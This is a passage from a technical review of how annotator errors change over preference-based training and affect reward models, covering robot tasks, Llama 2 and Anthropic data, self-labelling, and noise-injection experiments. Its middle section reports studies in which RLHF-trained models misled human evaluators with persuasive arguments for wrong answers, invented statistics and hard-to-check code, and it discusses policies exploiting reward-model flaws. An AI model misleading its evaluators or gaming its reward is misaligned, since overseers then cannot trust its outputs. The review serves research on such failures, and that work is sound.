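| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task. But the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than random pairs for standing and walking, and their lead over random pairs for running was within the variation between runs. This may be because people agree most on obvious pairs, and a reward model learns little from them about pairs that are harder to judge.

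The test was also weak. Only about 30 pairs per task had even moderate agreement in the first round, so people disagreed a good deal on most of the pairs in the "highest agreement" set. The highest and lowest sets shared 27 pairs because only 173 were usable. Selecting by agreement might work differently in later rounds, when agreement was higher, but the researchers did not test this.

### Whether people judge less well near the target

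Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able than the synthetic annotator to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. The late drop in the match rate for walking supports this, since it came around when the policies began to diverge. Shrinking reward gaps are a plausible cause.

The other two tasks, standing and running, fit the conclusion poorly. Their match rates did not fall in the last rounds, yet the policies trained on human labels fell behind on them too. Standing had the largest shortfall, so if worse late labels were the main cause, its match rate should have fallen the most.

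The standing robot wasn't close to the target either, by the study's measure. Its policy earned about 60% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, both while people were giving feedback and afterwards. So in the last round for standing, people were judging a policy that was mediocre, at least as measured by the reward.

The crowd may have seen that policy differently. If people had been unable to see the remaining differences, they should have disagreed more or called more ties. Instead, agreement rose and ties became steadily rarer. This suggests people were following a shared idea of good standing that differed from the reward, though a shared misperception would produce the same pattern. The researchers could learn more by showing people clips from the human-trained and synthetic-trained policies side by side. If people prefer the human-trained robot, the labels conveyed what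 they wanted, whereas a preference for the other robot would mean something went wrong between their preferences and the policy.

Early clips can be harder to judge than late ones. The walkers' first clips came after aimless exploration, and Mu and colleagues note that this kind of training often doesn't produce clearly distinguishable behaviour. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, found a similar difficulty with an AI annotator, GPT-4o-mini, which read a simulated robot arm's movements as text. Its labels matched the true reward only 58.2% of the time, and the policy remained poor.

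Tu and colleagues then asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and discarded pairs with conflicting answers. Accuracy rose to 64.8%. Next they had the AI model write imaginary, better movements as extra training data for the reward model. The policy improved, and accuracy on its clips rose to 72.3%. The annotator and the checking procedure had not changed, so in this case the better policy made the labels more accurate. These figures are averages from separate training runs, not successive rounds of one run, and an AI model reading coordinates may have different difficulties from a person watching a video.

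The timing of the walkers' results allows another explanation. The policies performed about equally until step 190,000, when the labelling stopped, and then trained for 310,000 steps on a reward model that received no further corrections. Any flaw in the reward model had much more time to affect the policy. The flaw could have come from labels in any round, because the training data included all of them. To test whether the late labels were the cause, researchers could train one policy on human labels for the first eight rounds and synthetic labels for the last two, and another on synthetic labels for the first eight and human labels for the last two.

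After the first round, the human-trained and synthetic-trained policies each produced their own pairs of clips, so they differed in the behaviour that annotators saw as well as in the labels. The crowd also changed, because people could stop whenever they liked, and individuals gave between 1 and 1,897 judgements. Without old pairs mixed into later rounds, we can't tell whether the labelling itself got better or worse.

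Some of these questions could be answered without new labels. Metcalf and colleagues were able to compute the true reward of every clip, so they could remove the ties and compare errors at equal reward gaps across rounds. That would show whether the late drop for walking came from harder comparisons. If people increasingly chose the faster robot in pairs where both exceeded 1 m/s, the instructions would be the more likely cause.

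## Tracking labels over training: language models

Developers of language models can't look up the true reward as Metcalf and colleagues could. Their published records mostly show how strongly annotators preferred one answer, or how often a reward model predicted the annotators' choice. Both change as the policy improves, but neither measures the annotators' error rate. The few direct counts of annotators' mistakes come from experiments on questions with known answers, in which people judged one answer at a time.

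### Fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2

The most detailed record comes from Llama 2, a chat model Meta released in 2023 that is far weaker than today's models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches while training five successive versions of the policy. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and had to choose between two answers. The answers came from different variants of the model, often the newest version and the one before it. The annotator then rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

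| Batch | Comparisons | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 210 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 251 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 |

Over the 14 batches, the share of choices rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose steeply and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues plot this trend without stating the percentages. They attribute it to the improving policy, since choosing between two equally good answers is hard.

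Other changes may have contributed. Meta asked the annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and the answers grew about 60% longer. Meta also kept hiring annotators, and newcomers may use a rating scale differently from experienced annotators.

Whatever the cause, the ratings are good evidence that annotators saw more near-ties. If errors become more common as the reward gap shrinks, the error rate probably rose too, but we can't tell from the ratings by how much. Suppose the share of "negligibly better / unsure" choices grew from 10% to 30%, and annotators erred on 10% of all other pairs. If they erred on 45% of the near-ties, the overall error rate rose from 13.5% to 20.5%. If they erred on 30% of them, it rose only from 12% to 16%. The ratings also don't reveal mistakes that annotators make with confidence, since someone who falls for a fluent but false answer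 may well rate it "significantly better".

Meta's labelling sped up over time. More than half of its comparisons came from the last four batches, against 6% from the first four, so errors in the late batches would have mattered a good deal. In the Atari study, labelling slowed down over the run, so early labels dominated the store.

### What a reward model's accuracy can show

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and checked how often its reward models agreed with the annotators. It had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table gives each model's accuracy on its own kind of data:

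| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, the reward models predicted the annotators' choices little better than a coin toss would. It is tempting to conclude that those labels were nearly random, but "accuracy" here means agreement with the label, and either side could be wrong. The correction for an imperfect standard applies here, with the reward model in place of the expert. If r is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly by the true reward, A is its rate of agreement with the labels, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators', their error rate is

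ε = (r − A) / (2r − 1)

For the closest helpfulness pairs, A is 54.7%. The implied share of wrong labels is 41% if the reward model ranks 75% of these pairs correctly, 27% if it ranks 60% correctly, and zero if it ranks 54.7% correctly. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the reward model learned from the same annotators and probably shares some of their mistakes.

A shift towards near-ties can lower the average accuracy even if nothing else changes. Suppose an early batch contains 30% "significantly better", 35% "better", 25% "slightly better" and 10% "negligibly better" choices, and a late batch contains 10%, 25%, 35% and 30%, in the same order. With the helpfulness accuracies in the table, the average falls from 68.5% to 62.7%.

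Touvron and colleagues also report that annotators agreed with each other more when the answers were clearly different. In a separate evaluation, three people rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, measured by a score where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.37 when the models were similar in quality to 0.55 when one was clearly better. Close pairs were again harder to judge, though people can disagree without either of them being wrong.

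Experts could have re-labelled the held-out comparisons to estimate the missing error rates. If they had re-labelled all 1,000 from a batch, an estimated error rate of 20% would have had a margin of error of about ±2.5 percentage points, before any correction for the experts' own mistakes.

### Anthropic's 2022 assistant

A year earlier, Anthropic had the same difficulty with its reward model's highest scores. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the better of two answers at each turn. The researchers then tested whether the reward model was calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities matched the workers' choices.

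Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated across all pairs. But when they kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: good answers may take more skill to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores.

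A reward model with low accuracy can still be well calibrated. If it predicts 55% and is right 55% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, though not very useful. Another test gave better evidence of a problem at high scores. The researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy to maximize the score from one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the one used to train it gave higher scores. At least some of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to that reward model.

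Bai and colleagues put the problem down to a lack of data on high-scoring answers, so they had crowdworkers compare answers from the newest policies. For about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. A final reward model, trained on all the data, was less accurate on the later comparisons. The last two columns apply the formula above to show two of the many explanations that fit:

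| Source of the answers | Comparisons | Agreement with workers | Wrong labels, if the reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly | Pairs the reward model ranks correctly, if 20% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 74% | 20% | 90% |
| Best of several answers (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% | 25% | 83% |
| Weekly trained policies | 22,000 | 67% | 29% | 78% |

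Bai and colleagues take the decline to mean that better answers are harder to tell apart. That is plausible, but the decline could also come from worse labels, a reward model that was weaker on new kinds of answers, or both. They expected that the crowdworkers had, if anything, improved, because the pool changed during the project. Their figures are hard to compare with Meta's because Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest level of preference, while Meta kept such pairs.

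Anthropic's researchers checked the workers' choices on about 320 comparisons from the two earlier sets, and agreed with only about 63% of them. If the researchers and the workers made mistakes equally often and independently, each group was wrong about 25% of the time. Without a similar check on the weekly comparisons, we can't tell whether the workers' error rate changed over time.

Some of the workers' mistakes had little to do with how close the answers were in quality. Anthropic had told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers with links that didn't work. A reward model that learns this preference can match the workers' labels more often, even though those labels are wrong under the project's instructions.

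The later comparisons were still useful. A controlled test compared two policies, one trained using 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and the other using the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Labels that are harder for a reward model to predict can therefore be more useful than easier ones.

### Models that label their own answers

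Some developers have the policy act as its own annotator: it writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains to prefer the best to the worst. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tracked this process in the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the chosen and rejected answers from every round, so the judge stayed the same throughout. Over the rounds, the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size.

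The gap can shrink because the pairs become harder to judge or because more labels are wrong. It is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, so it is negative whenever the policy prefers the answer that GPT-4o-mini scores lower. Suppose the two answers always differ by 1 point. The average gap is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 with 5% of labels wrong, and 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 with 45% wrong. This is also a ninefold drop, even though the answers are no more alike than before.

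Wang and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar, which suggests that narrowing differences between the answers were at least part of the cause. The share of pairs with a negative gap in each round would help separate the two effects. This share would be the error rate as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and a person might judge some pairs differently.

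Test scores offer indirect evidence that self-labelling can go badly wrong. In *CREAM* (2024), a Llama 2 model with about 7 billion parameters trained for two rounds on its own labels, and its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 49% to 40%. Accuracy rose to 59% when the labels came from an outside reward model, which also had help from the known answers. The stronger Llama 3 stayed at about 81% when it labelled its own answers. These scores measure the policy's answers rather than its labels, but the labels were the main difference between the two Llama 2 runs.

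### Human judgements before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the output of language models before and after reinforcement learning. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading:** A model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
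- **Programming:** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. The 10 evaluators, all students with experience in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run their own tests.

Each task had 250 questions. The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, and none of them saw the same question twice. For reading, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model made for the task and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

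| Training | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first and last rows, acceptance of incorrect outputs rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated these increases only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain them. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540).

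After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time. With 250 questions, the 95% interval is roughly 52% to 64%, so they probably did worse than guessing. Persuasive arguments for wrong answers can produce an error rate this high, and some of the arguments contained invented statistics. In the programming task, the later programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

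These are judgements of single outputs, and an error rate for comparisons could be quite different. As a rough conversion, suppose a person compares a correct and an incorrect answer by judging each separately, and guesses if both seem right or both seem wrong. If f is the chance of accepting the incorrect answer and t the chance of accepting the correct one, the person prefers the incorrect answer with probability

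(1 + f − t) / 2

If t stays at 80% while f rises from 41.0% to 65.1%, the error rate for comparisons rises about half as much, from about 31% to 43%. The increase could be smaller in practice, because reading two answers side by side may expose a flaw in one of them.

### The 2026 re-examination

The model in the reading task may have learned to persuade because it had little chance to learn the right answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original code and found several faults:

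- During training, the program cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens, although they averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question.
- Neither reading reward model saw the story at all. They scored an argument from the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward what sounded right but had no way to check it.
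- In the programming task, the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. This may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original reading setup with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study.

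They then gave the policy and the reward model the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it fell from about 52% to 50%. The reward also rose, so the policy was now getting it at least partly by answering correctly.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues put the shortened stories back but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests that the full stories account for most of the gain in accuracy, but they can't be the whole reason the decline disappeared, since it disappeared without them too. The paper says at one point that the missing information was entirely responsible for the decline, which is a stronger claim than this test supports. The team had too little computing power to test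 the new model and the added reasoning separately.

They also did not repeat the human study. They re-ran only the version with the general reward model, so the task-specific version and the programming task have no corrected results. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long text either. But the original paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the training as a standard set-up.

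The evaluators' mistakes were real despite these faults. People in the reading task had the full story and still accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. It is unclear whether a soundly trained model would produce such misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward deception, but think the original study greatly overstates the effect. Nobody knows how much of the 24-point increase would remain without new human judgements of the corrected model's answers.

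### Human accuracy at three points in one run

Measuring accuracy only before and after training doesn't show when it changed. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures it at three points. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Contractors then judged its solutions from before training, after 3,000 training steps and after 7,000 steps. They had 45 seconds to judge each solution.

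The design avoids several problems that affect weekly batches. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage, so the mix did not change as the model improved. The researchers assigned solutions at random and limited each person to four hours of work to prevent practice and fatigue effects. They used 75 contractors and excluded four who did no better than chance. The experiment produced 15,983 judgements, including those for another training method.

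The contractors reliably told correct from incorrect solutions before the model was trained, but became less accurate and slower on solutions from the trained model. The decline was largest on problems that the model could not reliably solve. Kirchner and colleagues show the decline in a graph but do not state the percentages.

The model's solutions had become longer, often solved the problem in several ways, and were largely unintelligible by the later stages of training. Near-ties can't explain the decline in label quality, because each solution was either right or wrong. The model also hadn't learned to please annotators, since a program checked its answers. Labels can therefore get worse during training just because the policy isn't rewarded for staying readable.

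However, some of the recorded mistakes may come from the standard used to score the contractors. The instructions asked them to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the researchers sorted solutions by their final answer. A contractor who followed the instructions and rejected garbled reasoning that ended in the right number would have been counted as wrong. This would happen more often as the solutions became less intelligible.

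Kirchner and colleagues avoided this decline with another model, which they trained to write correct solutions that a much smaller model would accept. Over successive rounds of this training, contractors judged the solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they did as well as on solutions from the untrained model. However, the new model scored lower on the maths problems than the one trained only for correct answers.

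In a pilot study, ten contractors judged solutions written to be wrong but convincing, and their accuracy fell from round to round. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result, as the researchers acknowledge. The pilot is therefore much weaker evidence than the main experiment.

No comparable measurement from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, for either human or AI annotators. These experiments also don't show how often people choose the worse of two answers at successive checkpoints. A developer could measure this by taking a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem from each checkpoint and showing annotators the pairs in random order. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% would require 680 pairs per checkpoint, which would take about 17 hours to label at 90 seconds per pair.

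## Testing what wrong labels do to the reward model

A rising error rate matters only if it damages the reward model and the policy trained with it. Researchers can measure that damage by adding a known number of errors to otherwise correct labels. Simple arithmetic predicts much of the result, and the predictions differ greatly between random flips and systematic errors.

### Random flips

Suppose an annotator prefers option A with probability p, and an experimenter then reverses a share ε of all labels at random. The final label favours A if the annotator chose A and the label stayed as it was, or if the annotator chose B and the experimenter reversed it. The probability of a label for A becomes

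(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the distance between an option's win rate and 50% by 1 − 2ε. If ε is below 50%, the option that won most comparisons before the flips still wins most of them afterwards, so enough labels will reveal the right order.

"Enough" can be a lot more. The uncertainty in a measured share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal weaker by the factor 1 − 2ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels for the same precision:

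| Labels flipped | A 90% preference becomes | Labels needed, relative to none flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 70% | 4 times |
| 40% | 58% | 25 times |
| 45% | 54% | 100 times |

The factors in the last column hold for pairs with a preference near 50%. For a pair with a 90% preference, the factor is higher, about 2.6 when 10% of labels are flipped and 9.3 when 25% are, but such pairs need few labels to begin with.

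Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of the same form for methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In their bound, the number of labels needed to keep mistakes rare grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from a logarithmic factor. It also grows when the model represents positive and negative examples similarly. They checked this by training Llama models on statements about particular traits, with up to half of the labels flipped. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for a trait whose positive and negative examples were far apart in the model's internal representation than for one whose examples were close together. A smaller model separated the examples less and was also less robust to flipped labels.

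Flips preserve the order within each pair, but a Bradley-Terry reward model can still get the order wrong between options that nobody compared directly. With 10% flips, no option can win more than 90% of its comparisons, so no measured gap can exceed ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. Suppose annotators compare A with C, and A's true reward is 5 higher. The labels then imply a gap of only 2.1. B's true reward is 4 higher than C's, but annotators compare the two only through M, which is 2 below B and 2 above C. Each of those gaps shrinks to 1.4, so the reward model places B 2.8 above C and ranks it above A. More labels on the same pairs won't help, but comparing A with B directly would.

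### Systematic errors

Systematic errors can reverse the order even within a pair. Suppose padding an answer with 100 useless words lowers its true reward by 1, but annotators' bias toward length adds 1.5 to their assessment. They then see a net gain of 0.5, so by the Bradley-Terry formula they prefer the padded answer 62% of the time. The majority is wrong about 80% of the time with 11 labels on such a pair, and about 99% of the time with 101.

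The overall error rate can understate the harm from wrong labels. If a sixth of all pairs differ in padding and annotators label the rest correctly, only about 10% of the labels are wrong. If those errors were random flips, collecting 1.6 times as many labels would roughly offset them. With the padding errors, extra labels only make the reward model reward padding more reliably.

Training the policy then makes the problem worse, because raising the predicted reward pushes it towards the answers that annotators misjudge. If it adds 500 useless words, the predicted reward rises by 2.5 while the true reward falls by 5. Random flips don't push the policy in a consistent direction like this, although a reward model that memorises individual flipped labels will still have some flaws.

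### Noisy test labels

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held out from training. As with Meta's held-out comparisons, some of the test labels may be wrong too. If a reward model ranks a share a of the test pairs correctly by the true reward, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

If a reward model stays 90% accurate while the error rate of the test labels rises from 10% to 25%, its measured accuracy will fall from 82% to 70%. Someone who tests it on each round's new comparisons could easily conclude that it is getting worse.

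Noisy test labels also make good and bad reward models look more alike, because they multiply every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With 25% errors, a real improvement of 4 points shows up as 2.

Some published figures have this problem. Gao and colleagues list a noise rate of 35.5% to 36.8% for reward models on Meta's comparisons. These are the rates at which the Llama 2 reward models disagreed with human labels, so every wrong label counts as the reward model's mistake. If a fifth of the human labels were wrong, independently of the reward model's errors, a reward model that disagreed with 36.8% of the labels would be wrong on only 28% of pairs.

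If the reward model makes the same mistakes as the annotators, such as preferring padded responses, its measured accuracy can be higher than its true accuracy. Detecting this requires test labels from a more accurate source.

### Running an injection experiment

An experiment with injected errors avoids these problems if the experimenter knows the right answer for every pair:

1. Label the pairs with a synthetic annotator. For written answers, a large reward model can stand in for the true reward. Researchers call this a gold reward model.
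2. Set aside test pairs and leave their labels clean. Include clips or answers from later policies as well as early ones.
3. Flip a known share of the training labels, for example 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Draw each flip once and keep it. If the program drew a new flip each time it used a pair, the errors would partly cancel out during training.
4. Keep everything else the same, including the pairs, their order, the starting model and the amount of training.
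5. Train several reward models at each rate, with different random flips. Record their accuracy and confidence on the clean pairs, in bands of reward gap.
6. Train a policy on each reward model and measure its true reward.

When feedback is collected in rounds, the experiment has to include the policy from the start, because labeling errors in one round change which clips are compared in the next.

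Experimenters also need to define "20% noise". Replacing 20% of two-way labels with coin tosses reverses only 10% of them, because half the tosses match the original label. If the original labels came from people, the flips add to existing errors. When 20% of labels are already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all the labels raises the error rate to 38%, rather than 50%, because some flips correct existing errors.

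### Results in games and simulated robots

Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes to their synthetic annotator's labels on all nine Atari games, using the full schedule of 6,800 labels. At the rates they saw in people, 5% to 10%, the mistakes had little effect on the score in most games but seriously lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge. The scores at each rate appear only in a plot, so both effects are hard to quantify.

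Montezuma's Revenge is probably so sensitive because many of its pairs are ties, leaving few labels with information about what earns reward. If 10% of the 6,800 pairs contain a real difference, 680 labels help the reward model learn what earns points. If a mistake can also turn a tie into a preference, a 10% mistake rate adds about 610 meaningless preferences, nearly as many as the useful ones. This is only a possible explanation, because the paper doesn't describe how the injected mistakes affected ties.

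The Atari runs also show how collecting new comparisons during training can correct some of the errors that wrong labels cause. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. The policy had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. As that behaviour became common, it appeared in new comparisons, and training on their labels corrected the reward model.

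Yang and colleagues tested noisy labels on the Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, using 2,000 comparisons of recorded clips and averaging the results over four tasks and five runs. The robot's performance declined gradually as noise rose to 20%, but was still better than with the competing methods. Near 50% noise, performance dropped for the preference-based methods they tested. On a two-legged walker, performance stayed about the same at lower noise levels and fell noticeably at 20%.

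These results are weaker evidence about reward models than they seem, because Yang and colleagues' main method doesn't train one. It first learns a general description of how the robot can move, then uses the comparisons to find the task within that description, so a wrong label has fewer things to distort. The noise may also have been milder than 20% suggests. They report that a corrupted preference became either the opposite preference or a tie. If these were equally likely, 20% noise reversed only 10% of the preferences.

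### Results for language reward models

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of different sizes on each. The table gives the accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a percentage of the highest accuracy:

| Reward model built on | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena votes | SafeRLHF |
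|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues describe accuracy as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped, which is too generous to some of these results. Random guessing is already 50% accurate, so a percentage of peak accuracy understates how much the reward model has lost. If the peak was 70%, a model that keeps 95% of it is 66.5% accurate and retains most of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 78.9% is 55% accurate and has lost about three quarters of that advantage.

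Still, most of the reward models held up well, and the formula for random flips helps to explain why. Flipping 30% of labels should weaken a dataset about as much as discarding 84% of it, or halving it 2.6 times. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of the SafeRLHF data improved accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. The flips should therefore have lowered accuracy by about 6% to 12%, and the actual losses on that dataset were 6% to 15%. Accuracy on SafeRLHF was robust to flips largely because it depended little on the number of labels.

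This experiment is less clean than one with a synthetic annotator because the original labels were human or AI judgements that already contained errors, and the held-out labels came from the same datasets.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, studied labels on a seven-point scale, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". They replaced some of the labels with random points on the scale and trained a Llama reward model with 8 billion parameters. They then measured its accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public tests in which the reward model has to give the better answer a higher score. A random point has the wrong sign three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven, so the share of reversed labels is much lower than the share replaced. The second column gives the error rate among labels that still express a preference,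 assuming that all the originals did so correctly:

| Labels replaced | Implied error rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues state that the reward model trained with 25% of labels replaced matched the one trained on clean labels. It did on RM-Bench, but it scored about 4 points lower on RewardBench. That difference may be partly chance. In a milder version of the experiment, RewardBench accuracy was 80.8% with three quarters of the labels altered and 84.6% with all of them altered, so separate runs seem to vary by about 4 points. The steady decline across the whole table is more convincing than any single step.

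The milder alteration moved each label one point up or down with equal probability. "Slightly better" could become a tie, but no preference changed direction. Although the paper calls this a "systematic shift", the changes were random, so they didn't test systematic errors. The reward model's robustness to them is not evidence that it would cope with annotators who always favour long answers.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used the Bradley-Terry formula to produce label errors, so the errors fell mostly on pairs of answers with similar gold rewards. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and much smaller reward models learned from the labels. For each new prompt, the small reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the researchers looked up the gold reward of its choice. The gain over an average answer grew roughly as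 the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This remained true when a third of the labels were wrong, although the share of variation that the curve explained fell from about 99% to between 95% and 96%.

A good fit shows that the gain kept growing in the same way, but not how much the errors reduced the reward. According to the accompanying theory, such errors can lower the guaranteed gain without changing the form of the law. A rough calculation suggests that the loss may be modest. Random flips at 33.6% would make 300,000 labels about as informative as 32,000 correct ones. If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, this would lower it by only 9%, compared with 19% for 600 labels.

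### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy measures only whether the better option got the higher score. The size of the difference also affects the policy trained on those scores, and flipping labels shrinks it. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities clustered around 50%. This can improve calibration even though the training data is worse. On UltraFeedback, the average calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.09 with 30% of labels flipped, because the original reward model had been overconfident.

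Smaller score differences can make a policy give the better answer less often without changing the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e raised to the difference in their scores. At a difference of 2.2, it gives the better answer 90% of the time. If flipping 25% of the labels reduces the difference to 0.85, that falls to 70%. The reward model ranks the pair correctly in both cases.

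A developer can partly fix this by lowering the penalty or stretching the scores. Ibarz and colleagues regularly rescaled their reward model's output for a similar reason, since reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of rewards. But stretching the scores also magnifies their random errors and can't restore the original proportions between them. With 25% of labels flipped, a true gap of 4.6 shrinks to about 1.1 and a gap of 2.2 to about 0.85, so an outstanding answer earns hardly more than a good one.

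Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy improves very slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. A less accurate reward model with more spread in its scores can produce a better policy in the same time. They did not study wrong labels in particular, but flipped labels reduce the spread of the scores.

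An average over easy and hard pairs can hide damage too. Suppose 80% of test pairs match a good answer with a bad one, and 20% match two good ones. A reward model that gets 95% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones right has an overall accuracy of 88%. If noisy labels leave accuracy on the easy pairs unchanged but lower it on the hard ones to 50%, which is chance, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points, to 86%. Yet a policy that already writes good answers can no longer learn anything from this reward model.

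Accuracy also doesn't measure how badly the reward model misjudges a pair. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model that misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, by an average of 3.8 and by as much as 20. A model trained with their own method misranked 282 pairs, by an average of 0.5. Part of the difference may come from the scale of the scores, which their method was designed to keep small. But when a policy produces an answer overrated by 20, training pushes it strongly toward similar answers.

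### Behaviour outside the test set

Even a clean and varied test set only covers behaviour already collected. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes reward models that made very few mistakes on held-out comparisons but led to poor policies. The reward models had picked up features that merely accompanied success in the training clips. Training then pushed the policy towards unfamiliar behaviour, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low. Noise in the preference labels was one factor that made this worse.

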